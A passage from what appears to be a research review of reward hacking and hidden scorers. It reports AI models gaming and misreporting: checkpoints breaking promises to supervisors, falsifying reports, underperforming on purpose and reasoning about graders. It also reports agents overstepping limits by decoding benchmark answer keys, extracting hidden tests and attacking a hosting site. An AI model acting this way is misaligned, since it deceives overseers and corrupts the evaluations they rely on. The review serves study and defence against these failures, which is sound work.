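None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that self-written tests are useless. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or make quick checks without creating a file. Their test files mostly printed values for the agent to inspect. On the bugs it fixed, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every statement that checked a condition. CodeT, by contrast, used tests to choose among 100 finished programs, and its model had no other feedback.

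### A prover that grades its own proofs

A proof in ordinary mathematical language can't be checked by running tests, so a person or a model has to read it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check its own proofs. They first trained a separate verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). This verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaws, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real.

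They then trained the prover to write a proof followed by an evaluation of it, using the verifier's rubric. If the output had the right format, the reward was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the quality of the self-evaluation, from 0 to 1. If the prover writes a worthless proof and scores it as perfect, the reward is 0. If it scores the same proof as worthless and explains the failure accurately, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-evaluation gets a reward of 1.

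Without this training, a model asked to write and assess a proof together tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training, the prover could work without the separate verifier. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and evaluated each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 evaluations. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

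This training is the opposite of withholding, since its stated purpose was to make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". Withholding the verifier afterwards would reduce this prover's ability only slightly, but it would also do little to weaken its tendency to produce whatever the verifier scores highly. The prover's training started from the verifier's weights, so the two probably miss some of the same faults. The mathematicians' grades are therefore the most important evidence in the study. Shao and colleagues also report that repeated revision improved proofs on another set of problems, but the verifier graded those proofs and could have missed the same faults as the prover.

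### Agreement among a model's own answers

For questions with a short final answer, a system can use agreement as its score. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the very questions they had to answer, without the correct answers. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The software takes the most common final answer as the label.
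3. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model with these rewards.

The system changes its own weights while working on the user's questions, so training and run-time use are no longer separate. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On an easier set of problems, the method did almost as well as training on the correct answers.

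The most common answer was right for only 37% of the AIME questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and three of ten attempts give 5, one gives 7, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The most common answer, 5, becomes the label, so the three 5s wrongly earn a reward and the 7 wrongly earns none. The other six answers correctly get a reward of zero, so six of the ten rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues cite this effect as a reason the method works. It can't be the whole explanation, because every positive reward on such a question goes to a wrong answer.

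*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each training step combines many questions, and at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question comes from that question itself. Wrong labels on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push them in a common direction.

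To test this, they deliberately corrupted correct rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the original one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that favored short answers reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. The pattern of a rebuilt scorer's errors can therefore matter more than their number.

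Training on correct answers still worked better. After 20 steps, training on a model's own votes had raised its majority-vote accuracy on 500 new problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%.

A substitute for the verifier can stop working as training continues. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 contest problems. Accuracy on new problems rose for 400 to 600 steps and later collapsed, just as agreement among the answers jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model in science training that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It earned full reward because all its other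 attempts also ended in 0.

Majority voting favors the most common answer whether or not it is right. If a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes and each round of training doubles its odds, its share grows to 57%, 73% and then 84%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that a model can derive from its own outputs, including majority votes and several measures of confidence. Nearly every setting tested eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

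Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. A system that adapts briefly to one user's questions may therefore avoid collapse, but it can still become confidently wrong about them. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was almost always wrong, it settled on wrong answers to those problems but improved on others.

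An outside check can break this cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the vote, so that an answer the tool has confirmed can win over a more common wrong answer.

### A copy of the scorer inside the model

A system may not need to build a substitute at all, because training can leave an approximate copy of the scorer in the model's weights. This is easiest to see with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It uses no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the trained model is nevertheless the best possible one for an "implicit reward" that fits those preferences. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) gives this reward as

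r = β log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. With β = 0.1, an answer that training made 20 times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.30, and one it made half as likely has −0.07.

The formula comes from the usual training objective, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Solving for r gives the formula, apart from a constant shared by all answers to a prompt. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, to the extent that training gets close to the best solution.

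A running agent usually can't calculate this reward, because that requires the answer's probabilities under both the old and the new weights. But it doesn't need to, since the new weights already make high-reward answers more likely. The copy also has trouble generalizing, according to *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), and differences in the training data are one possible cause.

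A model can also apply its beliefs about a scorer to new cases. In 2025, Anthropic had teams of researchers try to discover a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts that training had given the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly, and that further training had taught it to hide them. One was that reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model also exploited supposed biases that it had never been trained to exploit.

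Such a model would keep acting on its beliefs without access to a scorer. But the researchers had planted these beliefs, which were false, so the exercise doesn't show that ordinary training gives models accurate beliefs about their scorers.

### How much the hidden scorer is still worth

The earlier example of choosing among 16 answers can show what a substitute restores. True quality and the scorer's error were independent, and each had a standard normal distribution. Suppose the system now chooses with its own estimate, which is equally accurate, and the hidden scorer rates only the winner. The winner's true quality averages 1.25, the same as with access to the scorer. The hidden scorer's average rating of the winner is

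1.25 × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the hidden scorer's errors and the system's own. If the errors are unrelated, the rating averages 1.25, so it is right on average. If ρ is 0.5, it averages 1.87. If the errors are identical, it averages 2.50, exactly as if the system had queried the hidden scorer 16 times.

The system regains the same ability in each case, but the hidden scorer is less useful as a check the more its errors overlap with the system's own. In practice, a system's own estimate is often worse than the scorer it replaces. If the estimate's errors have twice the standard deviation of the scorer's, the true quality of the candidate the system selects averages only 0.79, so withholding the scorer still reduces the system's capability somewhat.

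When the hidden scorer is a language-model judge, its errors probably overlap with the system's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for their accuracy. As models improve, a system's own judgment may therefore match a hidden judge's more closely, including its mistakes.

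Choosing a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that the two kinds made nearly all the same confident errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that shared errors also make a panel's consensus look more reliable than it is, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated.

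Hidden tests can be more independent than tests the agent writes itself, because their author may know what a vague bug report was supposed to mean, while the agent's tests repeat its guesses. Withholding good tests is therefore likely to preserve a useful check. A judge built on the same model as the agent may provide very little independent checking, even if it is withheld.

### Measuring whether the errors overlap

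As with a substitute judge, overall agreement is a poor guide to whether the system's own check and the hidden scorer share errors. A developer has to have experts or an exact checker identify the wrong answers, then count how many pass both. The baseline for that count is the share of all wrong answers that the hidden scorer accepts. If the hidden scorer accepts 2% of all wrong answers and about 2% of those that pass the system's own check, the errors are unrelated. If it instead accepts 40% of those that pass the system's own check, the two scorers share many errors.

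Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so the developer should compare questions of similar difficulty. The developer can also increase the number of drafts or revisions that the system makes using its own check, and plot the system's own score, the hidden score and the experts' score. If the hidden score keeps rising after the experts' score has leveled off, the system is finding mistakes that its own check shares with the hidden scorer. If only the system's own score keeps rising, the hidden scorer is still a useful check.

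A developer can count the toxic tests among those a system writes for itself, and check whether the hidden tests make the same wrong assumptions. The developer can also use Wilson and colleagues' method to check whether wrong labels from majority votes push training in a common direction.

A developer who has the weights from before and after training can also use the implicit reward to test whether the model has learned to exploit a known flaw in the hidden scorer. The developer pairs answers that exploit the flaw with equally good answers that don't. If training raised the probability of the exploiting answers more than that of the others, the model has learned to exploit the flaw, and hiding the scorer won't undo that. *Diff Mining* looks for unknown flaws by comparing the two models' predictions of the next word. Applied to the model from Anthropic's exercise, it picked out words such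 as "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate", which both appeared in the false beliefs the model had learned to hide.

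## Models that act on what they believe a grader wants

Hiding a scorer takes away feedback, but a model can still guess what would score well and act on that guess. Turner's 2022 warning about actors that want high ratings was theoretical. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether real language models behave this way. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

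A model is called reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking. A model that writes careful code out of habit from training will keep doing so even after learning that the grader prefers careless code, whereas a reward-seeking model would switch. A model may be reward-seeking in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

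### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Whenever the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeker acts the same as a model that wants to do what they intend. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader. Stating a new grader preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize the test. When a prompt described a grader whose wishes conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

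Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs through fine-tuning instead. One of their experiments concerned two ways of building a list in Python, a compact expression called a comprehension and an ordinary loop:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which users prefer loops.
2. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
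3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents.
4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

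An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preferences at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It used them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. In the same way, a model might adopt a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

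As a check, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. But the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. Changes between versions of one model are therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

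### Reward-seeking in o3 and in trained reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from the reinforcement learning that built up the abilities of OpenAI's o3. None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the other sets.

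A preference for loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models were then given a programming task that they could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the necessary access rights, a model had to promise its supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

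| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's policy against lying and reasoned that the grader would run unit tests. It called its plan explicit deception and carried it out. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

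Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed its behavior far less than learning that it rewarded honesty. The checkpoint had probably assumed all along that graders reward finished tasks. The documents' general emphasis on honesty may explain some of the drop to 9%, but both sets had that emphasis, so it can't easily explain why their results differed.

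Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the trained one. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. The original gpt-oss-120b was publicly released, so its 33-point gap suggests that reward-seeking also exists outside unfinished checkpoints, at least on matters of style.

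These effects are large, but they come mostly from short tasks, and the finding about growth during training is based on one training run. Fine-tuning on millions of words of false documents could also change a model in ways the researchers did not look for.

### Reasoning about hidden tests and oversight

Before the study of o3's beliefs, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined the model's written reasoning. It borrows the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The post applies the term to reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about a grader without writing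 it down.

In one impossible coding task, a late o3 checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and whether they would catch its workaround. Such reasoning, called metagaming, became more common during reinforcement learning, in tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, because metagaming also increased in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

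OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares the percentage of runs with metagaming before and after.

| Task | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9 | 2.7 |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5 | 54.5 |

In the log task, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, along with metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the quiz, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

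Metagaming was far rarer in deployment than in the evaluations. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These counts include only reasoning that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged, so the true rates could be higher. But undercounting alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The evaluations were designed to put models under conflicting pressures, which most requests to a chatbot don't do.

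Critics argue that much of what researchers call metagaming is ordinary reasoning about an ambiguous task. A model sees only text, from which it has to work out who wrote it and what would count as a good answer. Two people could write the same prompt, and one might expect the model to consider how its work will be assessed while the other might find this suspicious. Critics also note that people who use recent models every day mostly get useful work and rarely see the models try to outwit a grader. On this view, models chase scores mainly in tasks that look like exams. Some people who leave agents running unsupervised for hours report more cheating, though.

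The point about ambiguity is a good reason not to treat every mention of a grader as misconduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is not harmful in itself. In one of their tasks, successive checkpoints considered more and more theories about what earned reward, but their rate of misconduct ended about where it started.

Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the experiments that changed a model's beliefs. The late o3 checkpoint understood that it was breaking a promise. In another test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. These results are compatible with the idea that reward-seeking happens mainly in exam-like tasks, since Højmark and colleagues measured it only on particular kinds of task. If that idea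 is right, reward-seeking is most likely in work that comes with tests and scores, which is also where developers would consider withholding a scorer.

### Working for an imagined grader

A reward-seeker that can't query its scorer has to act on what it believes the grader wants, but withholding the scorer may still change what it does. Suppose a test suite has one exploitable flaw, and a model has ten equally plausible guesses about what the flaw is, each requiring different code. If honest work passes 60% of the time, a model with ten pass/fail queries does better by looking for the flaw, because it can test every guess and is certain to find it. Without queries, an exploit works only 10% of the time, so even a pure reward-seeker should do the task properly.

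On a harder task, where honest work passes only 5% of the time, the blind exploit is still more likely to pass. The model would attempt it every time, and nine times out of ten it would produce work that satisfies neither the grader nor the user. Withholding the scorer makes most of these exploits fail, but it doesn't make the model less likely to try them. This helps if the main danger is that bad work gets approved, but is little help if the attempt itself does the damage, as when a model breaks a promise to a supervisor or falsifies a log.

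A model's behavior is also harder to predict when it acts on a guess about what a grader wants. Developers can study their own scorer to anticipate what a model would do to satisfy it, but they can't inspect the model's guess as easily. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might correctly conclude that it is in a safety test but wrongly infer that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones.

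It is unclear what a reward-seeker does when it sees no sign of a grader. Højmark and colleagues worry that nothing would then tie its behavior to its developers' intentions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it may act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. It might then behave in deployment much as it did in training, and keep any bad habits that training rewarded.

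Whether withholding the grader helps therefore depends partly on how the real grader compares with the one the model expects. If the real grader has flaws that the model would not have guessed, hiding it protects the user. But the late o3 checkpoint apparently expected a grader that rewarded only finished tasks. If the real grader had rewarded honesty, hiding this from the checkpoint would have left it breaking most of its promises.

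Developers can avoid some of this problem by withholding query access to the scorer while truthfully describing what the grader rewards. This gives the model a better target but no way to probe the scorer for mistakes. A vague description may not be enough. In AgentPressureBench, agents copied the public labels even though their prompts mentioned a hidden evaluator. The description also has to be believable, which becomes harder if developers have used false descriptions in tests.

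### Changing the motive in training

Developers could instead try to train a model not to aim at the grader. Apollo Research's article *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that this may be difficult because training can't reward a model for not trying to get a reward. If developers penalize a reward-seeker for lying, it may learn only that graders check for honesty in tasks of that kind. The article presents this as a hypothesis and calls for experiments on whether reward-seeking models are harder to align.

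One existing method changes what the model learns from a flawed reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrote training prompts to ask for the unwanted behavior. A model that cheats because the prompt told it to is following instructions, so training should do less to teach it to cheat when nobody asks. After training, the model gets prompts without the request.

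In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the single test in the prompt. Some versions of the prompt asked for code that would work only on that test. When later given ordinary prompts, the models trained with this request cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs without it. With two of the four wordings of the request, the model also did better than it had before the training.

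In a similar experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has since used the method in reinforcement learning for its production models.

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behavior in place under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on another model's obvious lies in answer to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for lies. When they used that prompt again with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that were absent from the training data. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own lies, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6%. In other tests, training on written reasoning also reduced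 the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

In some of the experiments, a prompt with the opposite meaning brought the behavior back. A model trained with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters sometimes did so when told never to. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that the problem persists in a variant that uses an invented word as the cue. All three new prompts in its main comparison raised misalignment. Negating the training prompt often still brought out the behavior, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that developers could find some of the risky prompts before release by comparing the model's internal activity under different prompts.

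This gap could matter in everyday use of a coding agent. If training prompts permitted the agent to do whatever made the tests pass, a user who asks it to "make the tests pass" may nearly repeat that cue. Apollo's article also predicts that inoculation can slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. If a model had not noticed a conflict between the reward and the developers' wishes, the added instruction might even draw its attention to one.

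In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead try to get the model to imagine a better grader. Each training prompt describes the evaluator that will score the answer. After training, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any the model has encountered.

In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. Agreeing with a wrong answer therefore earned more than correcting it whenever s was above 1. The training prompts included labels showing how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers when the label was zero, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. But the effect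 did not appear in three of the nine training runs.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% without the labels, but it had scored 82% before any of this training. Both experiments are small. The method also teaches a model to adjust its behavior to its evaluator, which is close to what Højmark and colleagues tried to detect, and it helps only as long as the model acts on the label.

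Developers who try any of these remedies need a way to tell whether it changed the model's motive or only made the motive harder to see. Redwood Research warns that training away the visible signs of reward-seeking could favor models with less noticeable motives, such as a desire to be deployed. It recommends keeping some high-quality scorers out of training so that developers can use them to notice reward hacking.

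## Agents that look for the tests they were not shown

An agent that can't query its scorer may still be able to reach it by using a web browser or a command line to look for the hidden tests or expected answers. Developers and evaluators caught several agents doing this in 2026. The cases below come from evaluations, where somebody reviews the transcripts, so they are a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use.

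### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can find information on the web. The agent can search, open pages and run code, but it isn't given the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic described runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. The key was online but encoded, so the model had to find and decode it. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

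Two stolen answers would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the score on one pass through the benchmark. The attempts matter more as evidence about hiding a scorer, because the model found out that an answer key existed and where it was without being told.

Anthropic had published its scores a month earlier and corrected them after improving its detection software. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the new software flagged 11 answers in a run where one agent delegated work to others. It doesn't distinguish deliberate searches for the key from answers the agents found by accident. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

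If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24. An agent that retrieves an answer might also have been able to work it out. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found that only 5 of 11 flagged answers were still right after the same treatment.

### Hidden tests in MirrorCode and METR's task suite

The same model tried much more often on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. Agents must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code or some of the tests. According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version. It tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading criteria from the testing software.

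In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly on METR's own suite of software tasks. On one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR gave no overall percentage for cheating, but it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

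The cheating made Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose ten tasks each take a person 20 hours, and an agent solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the agent's success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the four cheats are discarded, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

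For Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. That figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.6 did with most of its flagged BrowseComp questions. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change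 its conclusions.

### Published fixes for old bugs

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed. The evaluators hide the tests and the reference solution, but the fix is often still on the public web or in the project's version history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In a few of the cases Jain describes, agents found the hidden tests.

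Cursor then removed the project histories and blocked web access except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, the GPT models' scores fell by between one and four points.

If Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes, it did so on about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. The model could therefore probably solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. The proportion is higher if some of the drop came from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

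Looking up a fix is also less clearly wrong than breaking into a scorer. A programmer who finds that someone has already repaired a bug would normally use the repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) grades agents' shortcuts by how far they go beyond an engineer's legitimate access, and puts looking up later fixes at the low end of this scale.

### What may have prompted the attempts

The most serious case came in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a hidden scorer worked.

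Many of those agents were given impossible tasks by mistake. As in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents that couldn't succeed honestly had more reason to look for another way. OpenAI had also deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for these runs. For that reason, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat the incident as proof that isolation can fail but draw no conclusion about how often it will.

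Prompts that encourage persistence can have a similar effect. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the cheating rates it measures. Anthropic ran BrowseComp at maximum effort, with up to ten million tokens per question for a single agent, which is enough to try many unusual approaches after ordinary searches fail.

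Agents are also likely to find answers by accident when answer keys are public. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer medical questions by searching the web. Many of the questions come from exams that websites reproduce with their answers, so a search for the medical facts can turn up the answer. A count of retrieved answers therefore overstates how often agents set out to find them.

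These caveats make it hard to infer a model's motives from these rates, or to predict how it would behave on well-designed tasks. They are less reassuring for a developer who wants to keep a scorer hidden, because real users also assign broken tasks and tell agents not to give up, and an agent that finds the tests by accident has still seen them.

### Unlisted and unreachable scorers

A scorer is unlisted if the agent's tools can reach it but nobody tells the agent where it is, as with the BrowseComp key and the published bug fixes. It is unreachable if no file, tool or network connection available to the agent leads to it. Only an unreachable scorer is reliably withheld, because a sufficiently capable agent can find an unlisted one even if the evaluation hasn't changed.

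Angulo and colleagues divide the answers an agent might obtain during a run into three groups: those in its working environment, those on the web, and those it can reach only by breaking through its isolation. Deleting files removes the first group, and cutting off the network blocks the second. They don't accept instructions such as "do not look for the answers" as a control, because the evaluation would then depend on the tested system obeying them.

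Deleting the answers takes some care. *Maco-RL* (2026), a training method for agents, found that models recovered solutions from project histories and leftover copies of the finished code. It removed both and prevented agents' changes to protected test files from affecting the final score. *CodeLift* (2026) turned off the network and replaced each project's history with a single entry in all training and evaluation runs.

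The released version of MirrorCode shows that an isolated agent can still get useful feedback. The agent can run the original program to see how it behaves and check its work against visible tests as often as it likes. It has no internet access, and Epoch AI copies its code to a separate environment for scoring, without the original program. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded. This is much better evidence that the isolation works than a low cheating rate among agents with ordinary instructions, although a more capable agent might still succeed.

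### Fresh tests and detection

Isolation during a run can't remove what a model learned in training. MirrorCode's programs are mostly open source, so models have probably seen their code before, and Epoch AI can't rule out that memory helps them. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private. New tests reduce this problem, but they need new material as well as new wording. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark based on published case reports. Even if the questions never leaked, a model that has read the reports can recall the answers.

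Developers also need to detect attempts to find hidden tests, since isolation may fail. For another benchmark run with web access, Anthropic had a model review every transcript and people check the ones it flagged. Such reviews miss cases, as Anthropic's corrections show, and UK AISI treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds. An agent that breaks out of its environment may be able to alter the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately from the transcript.

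Few evaluators publish enough detail for outsiders to judge these measures. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 reports on systems that could obtain answers during a run, and only one report fully described its controls. The exact figure is uncertain because their two coders often disagreed about which reports belonged in this category.

### The cost of blocking the web

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions with and without web search. The last column of the table shows how often the agent found a page with both the question and its answer. All figures are percentages.

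| Benchmark | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, medical | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 |

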